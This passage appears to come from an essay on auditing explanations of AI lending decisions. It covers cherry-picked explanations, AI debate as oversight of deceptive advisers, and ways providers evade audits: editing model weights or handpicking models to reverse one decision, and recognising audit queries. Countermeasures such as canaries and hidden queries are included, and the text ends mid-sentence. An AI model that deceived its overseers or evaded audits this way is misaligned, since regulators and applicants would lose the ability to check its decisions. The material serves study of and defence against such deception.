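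Suppose half of all seeds give the refused applicant an explanation that mentions religion. A bank that tries ten seeds has about a 99.9% chance of finding at least one whose explanation omits religion. It can then publish the code and that seed, and anyone who runs the code with that seed will get the same explanation.

If the auditor ran other seeds, she would find that half of the explanations mention religion. This is useful evidence about the model but weak evidence of selection, because an honest bank that used a single seed would also omit religion half the time. A selective bank is therefore only about twice as likely to send such a letter. Ten such letters to different people would be much stronger evidence if the bank had drawn a new seed for each, since an honest bank would omit religion from all ten only once in 1,024 times. The auditor can calculate these probabilities only if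 she has the code.

A bank can make the same kind of selection without any randomness by trying several methods or settings and publishing the result it prefers. Committing to a procedure in advance would limit this, but checking the published result can't show that the bank did so.

### The case against explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a complicated model has decided, don't serve the law's purposes in adversarial settings. In these settings, the explainer and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Their standard example is a refused loan. They distinguish such settings from cooperative ones, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model.

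Their argument starts with why people want explanations: to decide whether to trust a system, to contest a decision or to do better next time. An explanation serves these purposes only if it is correct, but a complicated model's decision usually has no single true reason against which to check an explanation. The bank can therefore choose among many defensible explanations, and it has no incentive to choose one that helps the applicant sue. Someone who regularly gives explanations to the same person may lose her trust by misleading her, but a bank that writes to an applicant once has less to lose.

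Several of their experiments show how much the choice matters. For one person in US census data, SHAP gave age a large score, while scores based on DiCE ranked capital gains first. In another experiment, two models trained on medical data agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even when the predictions matched. In a third, the SHAP scores of a model that diagnosed breast cancer with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of a model trained on random labels. These examples don't establish how often a bank could find an explanation that suits it.

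The examiner needs at least query access to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model. With that access, she can test the decisions for discrimination directly, using cases she chooses. Bordt and colleagues conclude that she should ignore the bank's explanations because they are then useless to her.

They accept that explanations can identify some of the factors behind a decision. They also expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models simple enough to understand directly, though they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

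### How far the argument reaches

Some questions about reasons have definite answers even when there is no unique true reason. In the points example, nobody can say whether income or time in the job was *the* reason for the refusal, but we can say that religion B would have led to approval. A bank therefore can't defend its silence about religion by saying that explanations are ambiguous. This point fits the advice of Bordt and colleagues to test the decisions directly.

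Getting several explanations can also help the applicant. Wachter and colleagues suggested in their original proposal that several diverse counterfactuals may be more useful than the closest one, and Brughmans and colleagues cite similar arguments. If the only explanation is that the bank would have approved her if she were a man, a second one about income gives her something to act on. But the bank still chooses which explanations she sees. If 10 out of 100 counterfactuals mention religion and an honest bank picks five at random, there is a 58% chance that none of the five will mention it. So five explanations that don't mention religion are weak evidence that it played no part in the decision.

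The explanations also still have some use when an examiner can query the model. A direct test can show that a model uses gender, but proving deception also requires the letters, as it does with incoherent pairs. The applicant, unlike an examiner, can't query the model, and knowing that £45,000 would have been enough may save her from another failed application.

Her interests and the bank's also partly overlap, since the bank makes money by lending to people who can repay. It may want to give her accurate advice about income while hiding the role of religion. Bordt and colleagues are right that the explanation is least reliable where she most needs it to challenge the bank, but she can still use the advice about income, which serves them both.

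### When an omission is deceptive

Every explanation omits something, so an omission doesn't by itself make an explanation misleading. An omission is harmless, for example, if the stated reason would still hold after the bank disclosed everything else in the file. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (2026) formalizes this idea by defining a robust core, the smallest set of facts that is sufficient for the decision and remains sufficient whatever else the explainer discloses from the same record. The paper proves that auditing for robust cores is computationally hard.

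Suppose another applicant of religion A earns £20,000 and has been in her job for three years. She has 35 points, and religion B would have raised this only to 50, so the bank would have refused her either way. "Your income and your time in the job were too low" is a sufficient reason, and disclosing her religion wouldn't overturn it. The same reason isn't sufficient for the first applicant, because religion decided her case.

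Even the second applicant can be misled about what to do next, because an omission that is harmless in an explanation of the past can be harmful in advice about the future. The bank can truthfully tell her that she needs £45,000 without mentioning that a member of religion B with the same job record needs only £30,000, which she would surely want to know.

Another possible test is whether the bank followed a fixed rule. Such a rule prevents the bank from tailoring its letter to what one applicant might discover, but the bank may have chosen the rule for what it hides. If a bank reports only changes that applicants can reasonably make, it will never mention religion, however strongly its model depends on it. For similar reasons, *Explanation Hacking* (2024) criticizes the preference for feasible, actionable advice and argues that explanations should aim at understanding instead. In *The Hidden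 Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warn more generally that explanations highlighting a few features give decision makers unchecked power.

The definition of cherry-picking doesn't settle whether an explanation is misleading either, because it takes the lender's rule for choosing explanations as given. Hinns and colleagues say that they don't address whether the rule itself is fair. Their definition also counts some innocent choices as cherry-picking. In another of their examples, the counterfactual with the fewest changes is that the model would have accepted a 25-year-old applicant if he were 70. A lender who recommends a higher income instead has cherry-picked under a fewest-changes rule, but has given the applicant more useful advice.

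Choosing a rule after seeing the candidates is more suspicious, though it can be innocent for the same reason. A useful test is whether the lender would have made the same change if the top candidate had not mentioned gender, but the lender may be the only one who knows.

A third test is whether the applicant would object if she learned what the bank left out. This test counts the convenient fixed rule as deceptive and excuses the lender who spares someone a 45-year wait. But people can object to omissions that deceive nobody, such as a bank's refusal to reveal how it detects fraud. The table applies the last two tests to five cases.

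| What the bank does | Rule fixed beforehand? | Would she object? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always reports the change with the fewest features, which leaves out a minor effect of savings. | Yes | No | No |
| It decides to report only changes that applicants can make, in order to keep religion out of its letters. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It sees that a change of religion ranks first, then switches to another measure. | No | Yes | Yes |
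| It sees that "wait 45 years" ranks first, and suggests a higher income instead. | No | No | No |
| It keeps its fraud checks secret, and every letter says so. | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither test matches the last column in every row. In both deceptive cases, the letter leads the applicant to believe that nothing like religion mattered, the missing fact would correct that belief, and the bank chose what to include so that she would not learn that fact. The bank with the secret fraud checks also withholds something she wants to know, but it tells her that it has left something out.

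A bank that innocently prefers to give practical advice can do the same by adding that its letters mention only things applicants can change and may leave out reasons that mattered more. The applicant still wouldn't know whether religion played a part, but she would know that she couldn't rule it out just because the letter didn't mention it. A bank that is breaking the law has a reason not to add that sentence, because it could prompt her to ask what the other reasons were.

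## How can someone who knows less than the explainer still learn from the explanation?

The refused applicant knows less than the bank about how its model works, a gap economists call an information asymmetry, and careful reading won't close it. People can still learn from explanations despite such a gap, as patients do from doctors and drivers do from mechanics. How much the applicant can learn depends on how far the bank's interests differ from hers and whether anyone can verify what the bank tells her.

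### When nobody can check the message

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act without knowing it. Economists call this cheap talk because sending a message is free and nobody can verify it. They prove that when the two sides want different things, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the fact falls in.

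In the standard example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants her action to match the number, and the sender wants her action to exceed it by a fixed bias b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that side wants.

Suppose a bank's chatbot knows what size of loan would suit a customer, anywhere from £0 to £100,000. The bank earns more from larger loans and would like her to borrow £5,000 more than suits her, so b = 0.05. If she believed every figure, the chatbot would add £5,000 each time. She would learn to subtract £5,000, the chatbot would start adding £10,000, and so on. Exact figures can't survive this, but rough ones can:

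| The chatbot's message | Loan that would suit her | Loan she takes |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | £0 to £13,333 | £6,667 |
| "Medium" | £13,333 to £46,667 | £30,000 |
| "Large" | £46,667 to £100,000 | £73,333 |

The customer takes the middle of the range because that is all she knows. The chatbot has no reason to exaggerate, because the next message up would overshoot the loan the bank wants. If a £13,333 loan would suit her, the bank would like her to borrow £18,333, which is halfway between £6,667 and £30,000. If a smaller loan would suit her, "small" gets the bank closer to the amount it wants.

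With N ranges, the cuts between them are at

a₁ = 1/N − 2(N − 1)b and aᵢ = i·a₁ + 2i(i − 1)b.

For N = 3 and b = 0.05, this gives a₁ ≈ 0.13 and a₂ ≈ 0.47. Four ranges are impossible with the same b because a₁ would be negative. With two ranges, a₁ = 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero when b = 0.25. A bank that wants its customers to borrow at least £25,000 more than is best for them therefore can't tell them anything they should believe, even when a large loan would suit them.

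The three rough messages cut the customer's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) from about £29,000 to £13,000. But this is the best case. In another equilibrium of the same model, she ignores the chatbot and it has no reason to say anything useful. The model also assumes that she knows the bank's bias. If she thinks the chatbot shares her interests and takes its figures literally, she will borrow £5,000 too much every time.

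The applicant's letter is worse than any of these cases because the bank wants her to believe that the model didn't use religion, whether or not it did. A dishonest bank can write "we did not use religion" as easily as an honest one, so she learns nothing from the sentence unless she can check it.

### When the explainer can hide facts but not invent them

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that their models assume information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but can't lie.

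Suppose a regulator tests every bank's lending model and issues a certificate with a fairness score from 1 (worst) to 5. The five scores are equally common. A bank may keep its certificate secret but can't forge one.

1. If no bank published its score, customers would assume the average, which is 3. Banks with a 4 or 5 would do better by publishing.
2. Customers then know that a silent bank has a 1, 2 or 3. The average of these is 2, so banks with a 3 publish as well.
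3. The average among silent banks falls to 1.5, so banks with a 2 publish.
4. Only banks with a 1 stay silent, and customers know what their silence means.

Customers learn every score, even though they can't test a model themselves and the banks would rather hide low scores. But this works only if customers know that each bank has a certificate. Suppose the regulator has tested only one bank in five, and customers can't tell which. Banks with a 3, 4 or 5 still publish their scores, but those with a 1 or 2 can stay silent and be mistaken for untested banks. The average score among silent banks is about 2.9, so customers will assume that a silent bank with the worst possible model is nearly average. A customer who has never heard of the test won't lower her opinion of silent banks at all.

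The applicant is often in the position of that last customer. She doesn't know what is in the bank's file, so she can't tell which facts the letter could have included. If the model counted her postcode against her and she has never thought of that possibility, she won't notice that the letter doesn't mention it.

She has heard of religious discrimination, so she could ask about it and treat silence as bad news. But that reasoning also assumes the best banks can prove they are the best, and a bank can't easily prove that its model never uses religion, since that may require submitting every possible application. If honest banks stay silent too, she can infer little from silence. Legal penalties and audits can deter lying without making it impossible, so real letters fall somewhere between the two kinds of theoretical model.

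An opponent can make up for some of what the applicant doesn't know. If a consumer group also held the certificates and wanted to embarrass the banks, it would publish the low scores that the banks keep secret, and customers would learn about them even if they hadn't known the test existed. This works only if the group has the same evidence as the banks and can't invent any.

### A novice and two experts

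A reader may also have to decide which of two explainers to believe when they disagree about something she can't check. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose without becoming an expert. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He listed five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, appraisals of their expertise, and agreement from other experts.

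**Arguments.** Much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. They are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, true or not.

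**Agreement.** A guru's thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion if they would repeat whatever he said. Goldman makes this precise with Bayes' rule. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and the novice learns that expert Y does too. Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

AI models may not meet this condition, because different companies train them on many of the same texts. Suppose two chatbots each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and both say that a claim is true. A reader with no prior opinion should be 80% confident after hearing one answer. If the chatbots' mistakes are independent, the second answer should raise her confidence to 94%. If the second chatbot always gives the same answer as the first, she should stay at 80%. If it repeats 60% of the first one's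 mistakes, she should be about 86% confident.

**Appraisals.** Degrees and professional licences show that other experts consider someone competent. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are benchmark scores and certificates. Most benchmarks test whether answers are right, so a high score is little evidence that the model explains its own decisions faithfully. Goldman counts credentials as a form of agreement, so the appraiser's independence matters here too. A language model that grades another may share its errors.

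An explainer's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The applicant knows that the bank runs the chatbot and wants to avoid being sued. A second chatbot from the same bank would serve the same interest.

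Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true has shown her expertise to people who couldn't have made them. The bank's advice can build up a record in the same way, because applicants who raise their income to £45,000 will find out whether they get the loan. But no later event reveals whether the model used religion, so the bank's explanation of why it refused them can't be checked this way. Alice's lender, who hid the role of gender, would have had an excellent record for its advice. A chatbot's record may also stop being informative when the company replaces the model behind it.

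### Objections to Goldman

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he denies the general principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. He argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing.

A follower's opinion can count as evidence. Suppose an expert is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). She says that a claim is true, so a listener with no earlier opinion should be 70% confident. Now a colleague who has never studied the question adopts her view. He is careful about whom he follows, and adopts the views of 80% of good experts but only 20% of useless ones. His agreement makes it 80% likely that the expert is good, and the claim becomes 82% likely. The inequality above also holds in this case, because a good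 expert is more likely to be right and more likely to have followers, so someone can satisfy it without looking at the evidence himself. A copy of the same AI model hasn't chosen whom to follow, so its agreement still adds nothing.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It describes two strategies for the novice, assessing the issue herself or assessing the people testifying, and calls for abandoning the problem because attempts to solve it won't reliably lead her to a better justified judgement. This objection is strong when she has only the experts' manner and credentials to go on, and weaker when she can check a long record of their predictions. Goldman admits, though, that novices seldom have such a record for the experts they must judge.

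### People who hear both sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems debate each other. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer. In about half of cases that answer is wrong and the adviser's explanation is deceptive, so Youden's J is roughly twice the judge's accuracy, minus 1.

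*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories. The debaters, both GPT-4 Turbo, could read the story, but the judges could not. Over three rounds, each debater argued for one of two answers and could quote the story. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser (a J of 0.56) and 88% with debate. In earlier research, people who had read the story got about 89% of such questions right.

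The researchers made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating several drafts of each argument and choosing the most convincing. When language models were the judges, this raised their accuracy in debates but lowered it when they heard from a single adviser. A bank's more persuasive letters are therefore more likely to mislead when nobody argues against them.

People reading a story for the first time have no opinions about it to overcome. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 instead, with 34 judges who held mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. The AI advisers received sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

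The paper reports that debate helped mainstream judges most. Their final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with the single adviser, compared with 4.7 points higher for sceptics. But debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over the single adviser was larger for mainstream judges because the adviser made them less accurate and made sceptics somewhat more accurate.

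The published results also show how well these judges detected a deceptive adviser. They ended up accepting about 84% of the right answers that a single adviser argued for and 63% of the wrong ones, giving a J of 0.21. J would have been 0.23 if they had ignored the adviser and kept their first answers, so any ability to tell honest advisers from deceptive ones came from what they already believed.

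*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that when people were unsure of their own answer, language models persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. False arguments were relatively less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth. This protection was rare, since people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

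*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant judged one pair of statements before and after reading the debate. The table compares the three experiments. The first figure for Khan and colleagues is the accuracy of judges who had no adviser. For the other two experiments, it is the accuracy of the same judges beforehand.

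| Human judges | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | From 60% to 78% | From 60% to 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | From 61.4% to 60.0% | From 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | From 51.3% to 48.8% | From 41.3% to 57.6% |

The 16-point gain in the last row agrees with the earlier two results, but it would be weak evidence by itself. The debate group started below the 50% expected from chance, so guessing alone would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The groups were also small. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct judgements out of 92 with debate and 39 out of 80 with one adviser, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 24 points for the difference in final accuracy between the groups.

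### What the quotations contributed

In the study by Khan and colleagues, software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. When the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments, language-model judges became less accurate, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. These judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. Since the arguments helped the wrong side, the applicant might learn more from verified extracts of her file than from a well-written letter about it.

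Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without that evidence, the debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the original story couldn't tell.

Genuine quotations weren't enough by themselves, since the single adviser could use them too. When a single adviser misled people, it was most often because they had failed to get the crucial quotations out of it. This is the same problem as with selective explanations, where every quotation can be real while the one that matters is left out. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply the missing quotation. Debates failed most often because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

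Sources helped less in the COVID-19 study, where judges were no more accurate after advice from a single adviser who could cite them. A citation helps only if it lets the reader verify something they otherwise couldn't. A judge who doesn't open a cited scientific article, or can't follow it, has to take the adviser's word for what it shows.

### Where debate failed

Much of the benefit of debate may come from giving the judge facts they couldn't otherwise see. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others found that debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

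*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied such cases with programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another could agree with it or criticize it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. It made no measurable difference in the other two.

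The critic helped when it recognized wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its criticism. For example, a critic might supply an input on which the proposed program fails, and the judge could then work through that input. In the two unsuccessful combinations, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and treated its objection as one more opinion to summarize. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions held or failed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement, so a single independent objection may be most of what a reader needs.

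The language-model judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues also had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges often knew the answer already, so a skilled argument for the wrong side could lower their accuracy more than a good argument for the right side could raise it.

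Using more judges improved accuracy among people but not among copies of one model. When the researchers combined human judgements by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Panels of only Claude Sonnet 4 did not gain significantly from voting, and seven copies did no better than three. The researchers had told some of the copies to start from a false belief, and when most of a panel shared that belief, the vote preserved it. This shows why Goldman's warning about followers applies to models, though it doesn't measure how many errors ordinary models share. Discussion did improve accuracy in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but the researchers had also told those judges to play different kinds of people, so the mixture of models may not have been the reason.

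Advisers can sometimes help a judge more by cooperating than by debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to follow than a debate between two skilled speakers. But if both advisers make the same mistake, they won't disagree about it, and the judge will see only their agreement.

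A debate also requires two parties with opposing incentives. One model can write both sides, as in the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, but then nothing rewards it for finding facts that the other side has reason to omit.

Debate helped most when the judges hadn't read the story, and the applicant is in a similar position. But both debaters in that experiment could read the story. A rival chatbot that had seen only her letter could tell her that some banks discriminate and list questions for her to ask, but it couldn't quote the line in the bank's records that shows whether this bank discriminated. If the bank supplied the records, it would decide which lines the rival could quote.

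## What access does an auditor need to test explanations?

A bank can choose which records to give a rival chatbot, but it has less choice when a regulator, a court or an outside auditor demands them. The table lists five kinds of access and, except where noted, assumes that the bank hands over genuine material. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output.

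| What the auditor receives | Deceptions she can expose | Deceptions she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and documents | Letters that contradict each other or the bank's description of its model | A letter that leaves out religion, or a document that describes a suspicious step vaguely |
| Answers to her own queries | A model that decides by religion, or a published rule that doesn't match the decisions | Answers prepared for the audit, or a model edited or chosen to change one applicant's decision |
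| Training data and code | An edited model, or an explanation that breaks the bank's stated rule for choosing one | A model that the bank picked from many because of whom it refuses |
| The model's weights | An explanation that came from a different model | The bank's reasons for picking this model, or a different model in daily use |
| A procedure fixed in advance, with the data and code | A model or explanation that the bank picked after seeing the results | A procedure that the bank designed from the start to hide religion |

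The step from the first row to the second matters most for the refused applicant. Popoola and Sheppard point out that whether a protected attribute affects an explanation depends on what would happen if the attribute changed. Observed cases can't show this without assumptions about causes, but an auditor who can submit queries can change the attribute herself and look for an incoherent pair.

### Models edited or chosen to change one decision

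Two equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same person. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, studied how a company could exploit this. In what they call soft manipulation, the company trains many models, varying ordinary choices such as the type of model or how missing data is handled, and keeps one that makes the decision it wants. In hard manipulation, it trains a model and then edits the weights directly to change the decision about one person while keeping the others the same.

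Either kind gives the bank a practical way to do what the bouncer proof only shows is possible. If the applicant complains, the bank could look for an equally accurate model that ignores religion but still refuses her, then send her a correct explanation of that model.

Chou and colleagues prove that hard manipulation can change any one prediction while keeping all the other scored predictions fixed, if the model is flexible enough. Roughly, it needs at least as many adjustable numbers as there are distinct people in the data. Keeping 999 other predictions fixed places 999 conditions on the edit, so a model with 1,000 independent adjustable numbers still has one to spare. (The exact condition is that the vectors representing the distinct cases inside the model are linearly independent.)

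They tested both methods on four public datasets: HELOC, with about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit; COMPAS, with 5,278 criminal defendants; Adult, with census data on 48,842 people; and the German Credit data. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). A manipulated model's score had to be within 1% or 5% of the score of a model chosen in good faith. The table shows the share of people whose decision could be reversed.

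| Dataset | Hard, within 1% | Soft, within 1% | Soft, within 1% and passing other checks | Soft, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | All | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | All | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Adult | All but one person | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German Credit | All | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The other checks covered how well the model ranked people, whether its probabilities were realistic, and, where the data allowed, whether it treated protected groups worse than the original model did. These checks made soft manipulation harder but far from impossible.

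In the soft results, for about half of the people in the German data, at least one of the 26 models within 1% gave the opposite decision. This doesn't show that a single model could reverse half of the decisions, but a bank that wants to win one dispute only needs a model that reverses the decision for that person.

Hard manipulation was also less powerful when it had to push a prediction far past the threshold, to a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. This was possible for 99.9% of people in HELOC and Adult, 91% in COMPAS and only 30% in German Credit, where the performance test used 200 people. Suppose the Brier score is 0.17 and may rise by 1%, or 0.0017. Moving one person's prediction from 0.4 to 0.9 when the true outcome is 0 raises the squared error for that person by 0.81 − 0.16 = 0.65. Averaged over 200 people, this adds about 0.0033 to the score, which exceeds the tolerance, but over 2,000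 people it adds only about 0.0003.

### What exposes these manipulations

Chou and colleagues' table lists four levels of access, each of which adds to the one before. An auditor with only documents and outputs can't detect either kind of manipulation. Adding queries doesn't help, because an edited or handpicked model answers them consistently. With the training data and code, the auditor can detect hard manipulation, because running the code produces the unedited model. The auditor still can't detect soft manipulation, because the handpicked model really does come from the disclosed code. Detecting it also requires pre-registration, in which the company commits to a plan for its model search before starting it.

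The table relies on Chou and colleagues' assumption that companies will avoid outright lies, which could bring severe penalties, but will describe an edit as "post-processing" or a biased search as "model search". A bank willing to submit false code might pass the third level too.

They add that an implausibly large model file can reveal hard manipulation. The COMPAS model they edited, which combined many decision trees, had 616,100 end points for 2,164 distinguishable groups of defendants. But it had those end points before they edited it, so its size is weaker evidence, showing only that the model was flexible enough to edit.

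An auditor might instead train her own model and use real outcomes to settle its disagreements with the bank's model. Chou and colleagues tested Reconcile, an algorithm that settles disagreements between pairs of models this way. On COMPAS, when they had chosen the second model to reverse a decision, the reversed decision prevailed in 31% of cases, compared with 7.5% for a random model of similar accuracy. This difference arises partly because a random model often agrees with the original, in which case no decision is reversed.

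Pre-registration takes little effort for a single analysis, such as DNA evidence in a trial, but it suits lenders less well because they keep updating their models. Chou and colleagues recommend that lenders keep dated versions, so that a bank can't answer an applicant's complaint with a newer model than the one that made the decision.

### When the bank recognises the auditor

An auditor's queries are useful only if they get the same answers a customer would. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulators currently have to notify companies before an audit. A company that can identify the test queries can give them fairer answers without changing its decisions about customers.

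*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar real case. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the advertisements they returned. This made its platform look cleaner without systematic screening.

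Few answers need to change. Let d be the gap between two groups' approval rates, ε the largest gap the auditor tolerates, and n the number of test cases from the smaller group. Changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/n, so the bank must change at least

(d − ε) × n

answers. Suppose the auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each religion, and the bank's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other. If she tolerates a gap of five points, the bank can pass by changing 0.10 × 200 = 20 answers out of 400. An incoherent pair is even easier to hide, because the bank only has to give both applications the same answer.

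### Checking the answers against outside knowledge

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor use her own knowledge of what honest answers look like. Suppose she has 1,000 past applications labelled with the correct decision. If competent models get about 15% of them wrong, but 20% of the bank's answers to the audit are wrong, the bank may have changed some answers to close the gap between groups.

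An auditor has to keep her labels secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company knows which answers the auditor considers plausible, it can always choose a set of answers that looks both plausible and fair, provided such a set exists. A public dataset therefore does not protect her from a company that knows she is using it.

They also calculate how often the method would work. They treat a list of answers as a point in space, with one dimension for each question. The auditor accepts any list within a distance τ of her own labels. The nearest list to her labels with no gap between the groups is at a distance δ. The bank replaces its honest answers with the list closest to them that has no gap, and the auditor catches it if the new list is more than τ from her labels.

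The auditor never catches the bank if her own labels have no gap (δ = 0), and always catches it if δ equals τ. When δ is between 0 and τ, her probability of catching it with three questions is (δ/τ)³, or 12.5% when δ is half of τ. (The published formula gives 125% here because it subtracts a term it should add.) For a fixed δ/τ, the probability approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

The calculation treats every list she accepts as equally likely to be the bank's honest one. It also assumes that honest banks always fall inside the region, so there are no false alarms and Youden's J equals the detection rate. A real auditor would sometimes flag an honest bank with a poor model.

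In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling, the gap a company could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew to as many as 5,000 cases. In the other three settings, some of the gap remained hidden even with more test cases, because honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks and the auditor has to tolerate those mistakes.

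Lending probably resembles the harder tasks. It also has a special labelling problem, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The method replaces system knowledge with domain knowledge, which the auditor has to collect separately for each subject and can't publish.

### Hiding the questions from the bank

Godinot and colleagues take a different approach, in which the bank knows that an audit is under way but not which answers count:

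1. The auditor and the bank agree on a large set of applications.
2. The bank records its decision on every one, and a cryptographic commitment prevents it from changing the record later.
3. The auditor retrieves a random sample of the decisions by private information retrieval, a technique that returns the entries she wants without revealing to the bank which ones they are.
4. She calculates the gap between groups from her sample.

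The auditor also includes a few "canaries", applications for which she already knows the real decision, perhaps because someone submitted them as an ordinary customer. If the bank changes the answer to one, she has caught it. Suppose the bank changes a share s of its answers, and each canary has a probability q of going unrecognised. Then k canaries expose the bank with probability

1 − (1 − qs)ᵏ.

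The researchers calculated the effect for three datasets, assuming a q of 0.8. In one example, a company wants to hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups in COMPAS. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it would have to change 39 answers, and 50 canaries would expose it 68% of the time. If the same number of cases is hidden among 2,778, they calculate that the company would have to change 156 answers and would be exposed 90% of the time.

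This gain comes from the company's safety margin. Because the company can't predict the sample, it has to reduce the gap to below the limit to be confident of passing. Doubling the set doesn't produce the gain by itself. The company needs about twice as many changes for the same effect, but the chance of hitting a canary depends on the share of answers changed, which stays the same.

The published figures exaggerate this margin. In all seven settings, the number of changes is the number needed to erase the gap entirely. The theorem behind the figures gives a number that is enough to pass, but not necessarily the smallest one. For the COMPAS example, a rough calculation that assumes about half of the predictions are positive suggests that about 94 changes would give the company an 80% chance of passing, which was the researchers' target. Fifty canaries would then expose the company about 75%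 of the time, which is better than 68% but well short of 90%.

Retrieval is fast, taking about a millisecond per query for the smallest database tested and 3.6 seconds for the largest, and the bank doesn't have to change its model. Collecting a representative set of applications and finding canaries takes more effort. When the smaller group made up only 8% of the data and the gap was under one point, 50 canaries exposed the company less than 3% of the time.

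The bank knows the full set, so it can still improve its answers to everything in it and treat its real customers differently. Canaries address this only if their known decisions came from the service that customers use. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) similarly compares a company's audit interface with a second source that should reflect the same model. Both methods require at least one source of answers that the company hasn't prepared for the auditor.

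### A proof attached to the explanation

The remedies so far test decisions. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests the explanation itself while keeping the model secret. It uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is like a sealed envelope whose contents the bank can't change later and nobody else can read. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data.

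For the loan applicant, it would work as follows:

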